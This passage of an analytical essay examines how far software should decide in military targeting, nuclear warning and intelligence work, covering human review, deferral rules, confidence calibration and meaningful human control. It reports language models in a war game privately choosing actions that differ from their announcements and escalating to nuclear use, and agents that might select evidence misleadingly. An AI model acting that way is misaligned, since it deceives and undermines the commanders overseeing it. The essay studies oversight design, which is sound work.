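Giving advice in a crisis also requires judging how far to go. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and occasionally a random accident replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

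Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of its games. Only Gemini deliberately chose full strategic nuclear war, and it did so once. In two other games, an accident turned a lesser attack or threat by GPT-5.2 into full nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne points out that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. The samples are also small, probably six games without a deadline and eight with one.

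Models did not always act on dangers they had identified. In one game, Gemini identified the risk that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but it forecast only another threat. GPT-5.2's side then struck. Intelligence officers have made the same mistake about human enemies.

Such games can show that a model's behaviour changes sharply when its instructions change, which is a good reason to test advisory software under deadlines as well as in calm conditions. But a government cannot use them to estimate how often the same model would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis, because nobody dies in the game, the instructions describe a contest for territory, and every game ended with a winner. Newer models have also replaced the ones that Payne tested.

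People also did not play the same games, so we cannot conclude from the results that models are more aggressive than leaders would be. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues did include national security experts, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and Payne summarises it as finding the models significantly more aggressive. A government considering an AI adviser would need that kind of comparison for the model it planned to use.

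### When an agent chooses the evidence

Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that agents built on language models might leave the person in charge with little to decide, even if the agents are accurate. These agents plan their own steps, use tools, check the results and try again.

Her example is a commander who says, in ordinary words, that a hostage may be in one of several trucks and asks which one. Older software could look only for things someone had specified beforehand. An agent might detect that three cameras had picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothing, send another sensor to look, and report a probability. It takes the initiative by choosing when to look again and when to ask a person. It also interprets the order and the evidence. It can divide the order into smaller goals, and its memory of earlier cases can change how it treats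 the next one.

Davidovic reasons as follows:

1. Human judgment over a strike is real only if it forms a significant part of the explanation of why that strike happened.
2. The main explanations of why an army hits one target and not another are the commander's intentions and the information about possible targets.
3. An agent that combines the intelligence and manages the battle interprets both.
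4. The person who approves the strike at the end therefore contributes too little for it to count as human judgment.

She compares the agent to a police officer who gives a prosecutor the evidence against a suspect but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but an innocent man faces trial because the officer left out the video.

The analogy is persuasive in showing the power of selection, and Minab illustrates the same point without any agent. The outdated entry and the decision to bypass the warnings explain much more of that strike than the final approval does. But bypassing the warnings was a human judgment, made well before the strike, and it had a large effect. People can still choose which sources an agent may use, what it must show and which targets are off limits, and those choices may also explain much of the outcome.

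Davidovic considers a similar objection, that judgment during development and testing could be enough. She replies that an agent's changing goals and memory put too much distance between those early choices and any particular strike. How much distance is too much depends on the design. She argues that even when programmers write explicit rules for consulting a person, a language model will interpret them. This is true of rules written into the model's instructions, but ordinary code can block any target that lacks two recent images from different sensors, however the model interprets the rule. The agent might still choose misleading images, so this restores only part of the commander's control. Davidovic herself recommends including some components that no language model interprets.

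Her third step also depends on facts that are not yet public. She uses Lattice, a battle-management platform made by Anduril, to illustrate the job such an agent could do, but acknowledges that there is no public evidence that Lattice contains one.

An army could test her conclusion by giving several commanders the same case, with summaries prepared by different agents from the same raw intelligence. If the decisions depended mostly on which agent wrote the summary and hardly at all on the commander, the commanders would be contributing very little. If commanders often asked for missing evidence and changed the result, her conclusion would be too strong for that system. More accurate agents would not necessarily make the commanders' contribution larger, since they would have reason to object less often.

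### When a person is too slow

Sometimes a person could make a better decision but not in time. A missile flying just above the sea may not appear on a ship's radar until it is about 25 kilometres away. At 900 metres a second, it arrives in about 28 seconds. That leaves an officer very little time to study the track, and many warships have guns that can fire automatically at such missiles.

The pace of cyber defence is also increasing. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. This average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker records the first attack anywhere, so most organisations have somewhat longer, but a review that takes several days is too slow for an important system.

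Whether to remove the reviewer depends on what the delay costs and what the review prevents. Let *p* be the share of alarms that are real, *s* the share of real attacks that succeed only because the reviewer takes too long, and *r* the share of false alarms that the reviewer correctly stops. As before, *B* is the loss from not acting on a real attack and *C* the loss from acting on a false one. If the reviewer approves every real alarm eventually, automatic action is better when:

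*p* × *s* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *r* × *C*

Suppose one alarm in five is real, half of real attacks finish before the reviewer responds, and the reviewer stops 90 per cent of false alarms. Acting automatically is then better than waiting for the reviewer if a mistaken response is less than about one-seventh as bad as a successful attack. Disconnecting an office laptop for an hour easily meets that condition, but disconnecting a hospital's network may not.

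Even fixes that engineers can undo can cause harm. *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* (Linford, 2026) reports that bank executives and the NSA privately told Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused recent outages. The Cipher Brief is right to separate reversible actions from irreversible ones, but reversibility alone does not make *C* zero.

People can still exercise judgment without reviewing each decision. A ship's captain who has no time to decide each case can authorise a class of responses beforehand. She might let the guns fire automatically for the next six hours, in one stretch of water, at objects heading for the ship at more than 600 metres a second. Airliners fly at about 250 metres a second, so the rule is meant to exclude them. It also excludes slower missiles, but at 300 metres a second these take 83 seconds to arrive, which gives the crew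 a little time to decide.

The captain can explain that rule, answer for it and think about it for longer than 28 seconds. The rule still depends on the software measuring speed and direction correctly, and the Patriot crew's fatal mistake about the British Tornado began with a wrong classification. Authorising a class beforehand is therefore safest when the class is narrow, the sensors are reliable and almost nothing harmless fits the description.

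### Does a faster rival change the answer?

The Cipher Brief argues that a side that keeps full human control is certain to lose to an enemy that lets machines decide and act without waiting for people. In the formula above, a faster enemy increases *s*, because more attacks succeed before the reviewer decides. This is a reason to automate defences such as blocking an intrusion or shooting down a missile.

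But however fast the enemy becomes, *s* cannot exceed 1, and false alarms do not become less likely or mistaken strikes less harmful. Suppose one nuclear alarm in 10,000 is real, a human decision always comes too late, and officers stop 90 per cent of false alarms. Automatic retaliation would be better only if failing to retaliate in time were more than about 9,000 times as bad as a mistaken launch. That ratio is hard to accept, since a mistaken launch could start a nuclear war.

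A state can also make slow decisions less dangerous. Missile submarines are hard to find, so a country that has them can wait until after an attack to decide whether to retaliate, instead of deciding in the few minutes before it lands. Backup communications and dispersed aircraft help for the same reason. These measures are expensive, but they don't require anyone to trust a warning system completely.

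The argument from speed is stronger in ordinary battles, where hesitation can get soldiers killed and an error does less harm. Even there, it does not apply to buildings and other fixed targets, because there is usually time to check them before attacking.

### Accuracy and accountability

People often raise two different objections to full automation together. The first is that machines judge less well than people. Improvements in AI can overcome this objection, as they already have for many forecasts, but showing that they have requires tests that resemble the real job, including its deadlines and attempts to deceive.

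The second is that some decisions need a person who can give reasons and bear the consequences. Davidovic lists four purposes that people have in mind when they ask for human judgment in war: safety, responsibility, human dignity and stable institutions. Better accuracy directly serves only safety. Even if a system has an error rate of only 1 per cent, a family whose house an army has destroyed may want to know who thought the risk was acceptable and why, and Parliament may want to dismiss that person.

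A language model's ability to produce reasons on request does not meet the objection, because those reasons may not be what led to the recommendation. Payne designed the crisis game partly to examine whether models' stated reasons inform their choices. People also invent reasons after deciding. The more important difference between a commander and a model is that the commander can lose her command or go to prison for a decision, and knows this when she makes it.

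The best reply to the second objection appeals to the victims' interests. Suppose that in 1,000 strikes, officers would hit 50 wrong targets and software alone would hit 20. Requiring officers to decide would mean 30 more wrong strikes, and innocent people would die so that someone could be held responsible for their deaths. People who knew they might live near one of the targets, but not which one, would have good reason to prefer the software.

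This reply is strong if the error rates come from realistic tests and the software's mistakes are no worse than the officers'. It defeats the demand that a person approve every case, but not the demand for an answerable person, because someone can answer for decisions without approving each one. A medicines regulator approves a vaccine knowing that it will seriously harm a few people, and answers for that choice without deciding who receives each injection. A senior commander could answer for the targeting software in the same way, much as Champagne and Tonkens propose. The Cipher Brief similarly concludes that responsibility moves towards those who decide what a system may do.

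The reply works less well for decisions that don't have many similar cases to compare. Nobody can measure how often software is wrong about whether to start a war, because each war differs too much from the last. People also disagree about what would justify a war, and later events can't settle that disagreement the way they can show whether a forecast was right. Software could still estimate the casualties or the enemy's likely response better than any minister, but ministers would still have to defend the decision to the people who will fight and pay for the war.

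## How can authority be divided between people and machines?

Twenty reviewers cannot properly check 1,000 recommendations a day, and some of those recommendations hardly need checking. An organisation can let software settle the easy cases and leave the others to people. It then has to work out which cases are easy, and make sure that the people who review the rest are able to do more than approve them.

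### Passing uncertain cases to a person

In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should pass a case to a reviewer. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of *d*, and let *p* be the chance that the machine is right. The expected loss is 1 − *p* if the machine decides and *d* if it passes the case to a reviewer who is always right. The machine should therefore decide only when *p* is at least 1 − *d*.

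*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a review that costs 0.2 times as much as an error. The machine then needs at least 80 per cent confidence to answer, so it answers whether its confidence is 88 or 96 per cent. If a review costs more than half as much as an error, a yes-or-no question is never worth reviewing, because the more likely answer is right at least half the time.

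The table applies the rule to an invented batch of 1,000 satellite images that may or may not show a vehicle. The software is 98 per cent confident about 700 of them and 70 per cent confident about the other 300. A review costs 0.1, so the cut-off is 90 per cent.

| Arrangement | Errors | Cost of reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides everything | 104 | 0 | 104 |
| People review everything | 0 | 100 | 100 |
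| Chow's rule | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| Chow's rule with overconfident software | 140 | 30 | 170 |
| Chow's rule with reviewers no better than the software | 104 | 30 | 134 |

Chow's rule costs less than half as much as either alternative if the confidence figures are accurate and the reviewers are always right. In the fourth row, the software reports 98 per cent confidence on the 700 images but is right about only 80 per cent of them. It therefore keeps images that it should have sent to reviewers, and the army would have done better to have people review every image.

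In the last row, reviewers get 30 per cent of the difficult images wrong, just as the software would have done, so the army's 300 reviews don't reduce the number of errors. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives a medical example. Software that looks for melanoma may be poor at recognising the kind that lacks the usual dark colour, but the doctor may be even worse. Chow's rule would still send the patient to the doctor.

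Madras and colleagues propose "learning to defer", which means training the software on the reviewer's record as well as its own. In Chow's rule, the penalty for a review then becomes the reviewer's time plus the reviewer's chance of error on that kind of case. For the difficult images this is 0.1 + 0.3, or 0.4, so the cut-off falls to 60 per cent and the software decides them itself. But the method needs reviewers' past decisions and the right answers, which intelligence agencies often lack. Madras and colleagues also had trouble getting such data, so they simulated their reviewers.

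A single cut-off also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the commander thinks a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a missed one, and a review is half as bad as a missed one. A review is then worthwhile when the chance that the yard is hostile is between 50 and 97.5 per cent. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports from tests on remote-sensing images that separate cut-offs can also help when the probabilities contain errors.

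### How reliable is stated confidence?

Some language models judge their own accuracy about as well as a person does. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and asked how confident they were in each answer. The two best models had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), against 0.105 for a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Guessing at random and stating 25 per cent confidence would score about 0.19, and five models did worse. One volunteer is too few for a firm comparison, and newer models have since come out. But one of Google's newer models at the time had the worst score, 0.367, so an agency cannot assume that an upgrade will improve calibration.

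Harder questions can produce much larger errors. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometry that it gave itself at least an even chance of solving. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average stated chance of success was 62 per cent, but it solved nine, or 10 per cent. With a cut-off of 80 per cent, Chow's rule would have left nine problems to the model, which solved three of them.

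The model's confidence was still useful for ranking problems. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave itself at least a 75 per cent chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70. An agency with similar software could therefore use the software's confidence to decide which cases people check first, but not which ones they can skip. Labelling trucks differs greatly from proving theorems, so the agency would have to measure how far off the confidence is on its own cases.

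If software is consistently overconfident, engineers can compare its stated confidence with its results and rescale the numbers. But Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that rescaling does not make confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones if it keeps the answers ranked in the same order. One of the 11 models Shen tested got 89 per cent of a set of school science questions right, but its confidence was hardly better than chance at picking out its mistakes.

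Shen also asked when a model could safely answer without a person. The test required 95 per cent confidence that no more than a fifth of the answers a model gave on its own would be wrong. Only 3 of 22 combinations of model and task passed, and none did when the limit was a tenth. These were small models that can run on a laptop, so their failures are weak evidence about the best current models. The stricter limit was also hard to meet with only 200 test questions. In general, it takes about 300 checked cases without an error to be 95 per cent sure that the error rate is below 1 per cent. That assurance holds only while new cases resemble the tested ones, and an enemy will try to create cases that differ.

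In two other tests, software passed cases to a second model instead of a person. *System Switch* (2026) found that passing on the least confident decisions beat passing on random ones only when the first model's confidence was informative, and for two of the most accurate models it was not. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) found that passing on the least confident decisions often works remarkably well, but that other rules worked better when the data had changed or the second model was a specialist. An analyst who knows one region well is also a specialist, so an agency should consider who is available to review a case as well as how uncertain the software is.

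### Meaningful human control

Chow's rule can send the right cases to a person who has no real control over them. Campaigners and diplomats who want people to keep such control over weapons usually call for "meaningful human control", often without defining it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapted a theory of free will in which a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Their versions of these two conditions for machines are called tracking and tracing.

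Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If a commander wants to avoid killing children, the system must report children at the target when they are there, and only then. It also has to do this for the right reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies very well. It was actually detecting the snow in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

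Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers know the system's limits but think that only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the system. Nobody then meets both requirements, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think there is a responsibility gap.

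On this account, a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not have meaningful control. But a commander may have it without approving each attack, as long as the system responds to her reasons and she understands it. She should find out whether it responds this way before she depends on it, and its designers should make that possible. The account also implies that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it. The two conditions help establish who is answerable for an attack, but an army needs other rules to decide whether the attack is right.

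Critics object that the conditions are hard to measure, partly because it is unclear whose reasons count. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can follow its operator's immediate reasons perfectly while ignoring more distant ones. For example, an agent might find launchers as fast as an analyst wants but overlook the government's wish to keep a ceasefire.

Even researchers at Delft University's Centre for Meaningful Human Control write that methods for evaluating such control "remain underdeveloped". George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulator with a car that partly steered itself. On each automated drive, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to correct it. Afterwards, drivers rated statements such as whether the car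 had understood their intentions. The more the driver and the car had pulled the wheel in different directions, the less the driver felt understood. George and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence for their method. It measures how much control people feel they have, which doesn't show whether they can avoid a crash.

An army could test tracking more directly by adding an ambulance to an image of launchers and checking whether the recommendation changed. It could test part of tracing by asking the responsible officer to predict which of 50 images the software would get wrong. Such tests would catch a detector that had learned to recognise snow instead of its targets, but they cover only the facts that somebody thinks of changing.

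### Old data and second sources

A simple way to help reviewers is to show where each claim came from and how old it is. Reviewers are more likely to recheck a building marked "military, last seen in an image nine years ago" than one marked only "military". The date must be that of the last observation, because a clerk may have reformatted the entry last week without looking at the building. Much of the work is adding dates to old databases and carrying them through every program that uses the data. Reviewers will stop noticing the date if almost everything on the screen is old.

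Commanders bypassed warnings about old data before the strike on Minab, so showing the data's age may not be enough. Software can instead withhold coordinates until someone attaches a recent image. The age limit should be much shorter for a truck than for a building. A block will delay some attacks on real targets, and a block with no exceptions could protect a launcher that is about to fire. A named senior officer should therefore be able to lift the block and record the reason. If officers lift it every day, the limit is wrong or people are ignoring it.

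Requiring an independent source guards against errors that a fresh look at the same evidence would repeat, but it also means missing some real targets. In the earlier example of the yards, the second source missed about 5 of the 95 hostile yards the first had found. Someone also has to trace both sources to their origins to make sure they are independent. This takes time, and checking the software's output by hand can cancel out the time the software saved.

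### Keeping reviewers alert

Reviewers who write down their own view before they see the software's answer cannot simply copy it. In "To Trust or to Think" (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think first in an experiment with 199 people. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the advice did. But people liked them less, and army officers may look for ways around them.

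People who must commit to an answer before seeing the software's can become too attached to their own. In "Who Goes First?" (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI system. Those who committed to an answer first agreed with the system less often, whether or not it was right. Requiring an answer first therefore makes most sense where a wrong approval is much worse than a wrong refusal. It also roughly doubles the reading, and it cannot work if the software has already drawn a box around the object.

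People often miss things they rarely see, and planting known errors addresses this problem. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner that imitated baggage screening, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the bags contained one, but 30 per cent when one bag in 100 did. Many airports use software that inserts pictures of guns or bombs into X-ray images of real bags and reveals any the screener misses. This gives screeners practice and lets managers measure how often screeners succeed.

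An army could do the same with false target recommendations. If it planted 20 among 1,000 a day, reviewers who spent 9.6 minutes on each would lose just over three hours of work in total. If they caught 70 per cent of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 81 per cent, so the army would need several weeks of results to compare small teams. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests. The greatest danger is that a planted target is mistaken for a real one. NORAD's false alarm of 1979 came from test data in a live system, so separate software should remove every planted target before anyone can order a strike on it.

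### Records and refusals

A log of overrides can show where people and software disagree, and later evidence may show which was right. But a log that contains only overrides draws attention to officers who reject the software's recommendations, not to those who approve everything. It should also record approvals, how long each one took and what the reviewer opened. Such a log is easy to keep, but analysing it takes skilled staff, and for many targets nobody will learn the right answer. A low override rate may mean that the software is good or that nobody is checking it.

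Officers will also behave differently if they expect superiors to use the log against them. In an opinion piece for West Point's Modern War Institute, Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, writes that a commander risks unexpected casualties if she overrides the software's analysis with her own judgment, but that the software may also be wrong. An officer who fears blame will probably choose whichever option is easier to defend, and "the computer recommended it" is a convenient defence. Hawkins adds that armies rarely pair a system with someone expert enough to audit its output.

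An army that wants its reviewing officers to be able to refuse in practice needs enough of them to give each case the time it requires, and a rule that a reasoned refusal cannot harm an officer's career. Decisions will be slower, some refusals will be wrong, and some targets will escape. US aviation has had a partial precedent since 1976, when pilots became able to report mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. The regulator waives penalties for some unintentional violations if the pilot reports them promptly. The army can protect refusals and still hold officers accountable for accuracy, and that accountability reduced automation bias in the experiments described earlier.

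### Telling ministers that software was involved

The final users of intelligence may be ministers who never see the software that helped produce it. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and the eavesdropping agency GCHQ asked the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, how analysts should present AI-derived findings to these users. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Hughes, Carter and colleagues interviewed 30 people, mostly in government, individually or in groups. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials, none of them ministers, had to respond to invented AI findings about a threat to an election.

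The officials scrutinised these findings much more than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why, and wanted support from sources that did not depend on AI. They would have used the findings to start an investigation, but not as the sole basis for a high-stakes action. Those who knew most about the technology dominated the discussion. One of the others said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

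Hughes and colleagues recommend layered reports, with a main text that anyone can understand and error rates and test results available on request. They also want standard wording for AI-related uncertainty, training for analysts and decision-makers, short expert briefings before major decisions, and an accreditation scheme for the software. The analyst who writes the assessment would remain responsible for weighing the system's limits. Accreditation would probably cost the most, because it needs permanent staff who understand both intelligence work and machine learning.

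Under the scheme, analysts would combine the software's accuracy and past consistency into a single confidence rating, which would then feed into the usual terms for likelihood. A busy minister needs something this simple, but a single rating can hide weaknesses. In the drilling-rig example, one figure did not show that the software performed much worse in towns. The rating should therefore apply to the case in question, and the analyst should state in the main text any weakness that could change the decision.

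Hughes and colleagues also expect officials to want less assurance as they get used to AI, which may eventually make the briefings unnecessary. Familiarity is a poor reason to drop them, because it can make people less careful without making the software more accurate. A record of realistic tests would be a better reason. The study cannot show whether the officials' caution was justified, because they were responding to invented findings and knew that researchers were watching. Hughes and colleagues also warn that refusing to use AI has risks, because analysts may miss patterns in data they have no time to read.

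### Matching human involvement to autonomy

In the second part of their essay for the US National Defense University, published in April 2026, Annett and Giordano propose a different role for people at each of five levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns and makes recommendations | Interpret and check the output, then decide |
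| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes possible plans | Question its assumptions, then decide |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts them | Intervene at set points and hold compulsory reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within defined missions | Authorise the missions and build in ethical limits |
| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs its own actions | Test it beforehand and set limits in doctrine |

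Commanders could move a system up or down the scale as the mission changed. Annett and Giordano would add mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates, outputs people can understand, and logs auditors can inspect. Consistent with the experiments on reviewers, they argue that risk grows when people become less engaged, not simply because software does more.

The proposal includes no test results and does not explain how to choose a level. High-risk missions would get more human involvement, and urgent ones could have more autonomy with safeguards, but some missions are both high-risk and urgent. The definition of meaningful involvement is also loose. It covers the ability to "understand, allow, challenge, and/or override" what the system produces, so, read literally, it would include an officer who can allow the system's output but not challenge or override it.

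### Who should decide what?

When choosing how much authority to give software for a particular task, it helps to ask whether people would notice a mistake, whether they could undo it, how much harm it would do, and whether a person has time to think. Software can safely have more authority when people can correct its mistakes and learn from them. A shortage of time supports delegation only if acting wrongly would do less harm than acting late.

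Software is well suited to sorting images, provided that people check some of the images it discards. Suppose it discards 9,000 images a day, and 1 per cent of them contain something important. An analyst who checks 90 of the discarded images at random, for a minute each, will spend an hour and a half and find about one important image a day. The agency will still miss the other 89 or so, but it can use the sample to estimate how many there are.

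A report is easy to correct until someone acts on it, as the crews preparing to board the Chinese ship nearly did. Software can write most of the text, but an analyst should decide the main conclusions before reading the draft, and sign them.

In an attack-warning system, software should raise an alarm and start cross-checks without asking anyone, because a cross-check such as a telephone call to another command post does little harm. People should decide whether to believe the alarm and whether to prepare forces, since the other side may react to those preparations. A captain can, however, authorise automatic guns beforehand to shoot down incoming missiles within narrow limits.

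Software could have the authority to stop a military strike but not to approve one, because an officer can reverse a mistaken hold but not a mistaken strike. This division should change if realistic tests show that software alone hits fewer wrong targets than officers do. A senior commander could then authorize software to carry out narrow classes of strike and answer for the results.

| | Sorting images | Drafting a report | Warning of attack | Approving a strike |
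|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people undo an error? | Usually, if they keep the images | Yes, until someone acts on it | An alarm, yes; a retaliatory launch, no | No |
| Feedback | Fast, if people check a random sample | Slow, and sometimes none | Plentiful on false alarms, almost none on real attacks | Partial and often late |
| Time to decide | Hours for most images | Hours or days | Minutes | Minutes for a launcher, weeks for a building |
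| Harm from one error | Usually small | Small to very large | Possibly nuclear war | Deaths |
| Authority for software | Sort, rank and set aside | Draft the text and cite sources | Raise the alarm and start cross-checks | Hold a strike if the data are old or lack a second source |
| Authority for people | Choose what to look for, set the cut-off and check the sample | Settle the conclusions and the stated confidence | Decide whether to believe the alarm and how to respond | Approve or refuse, and lift a hold with a recorded reason |
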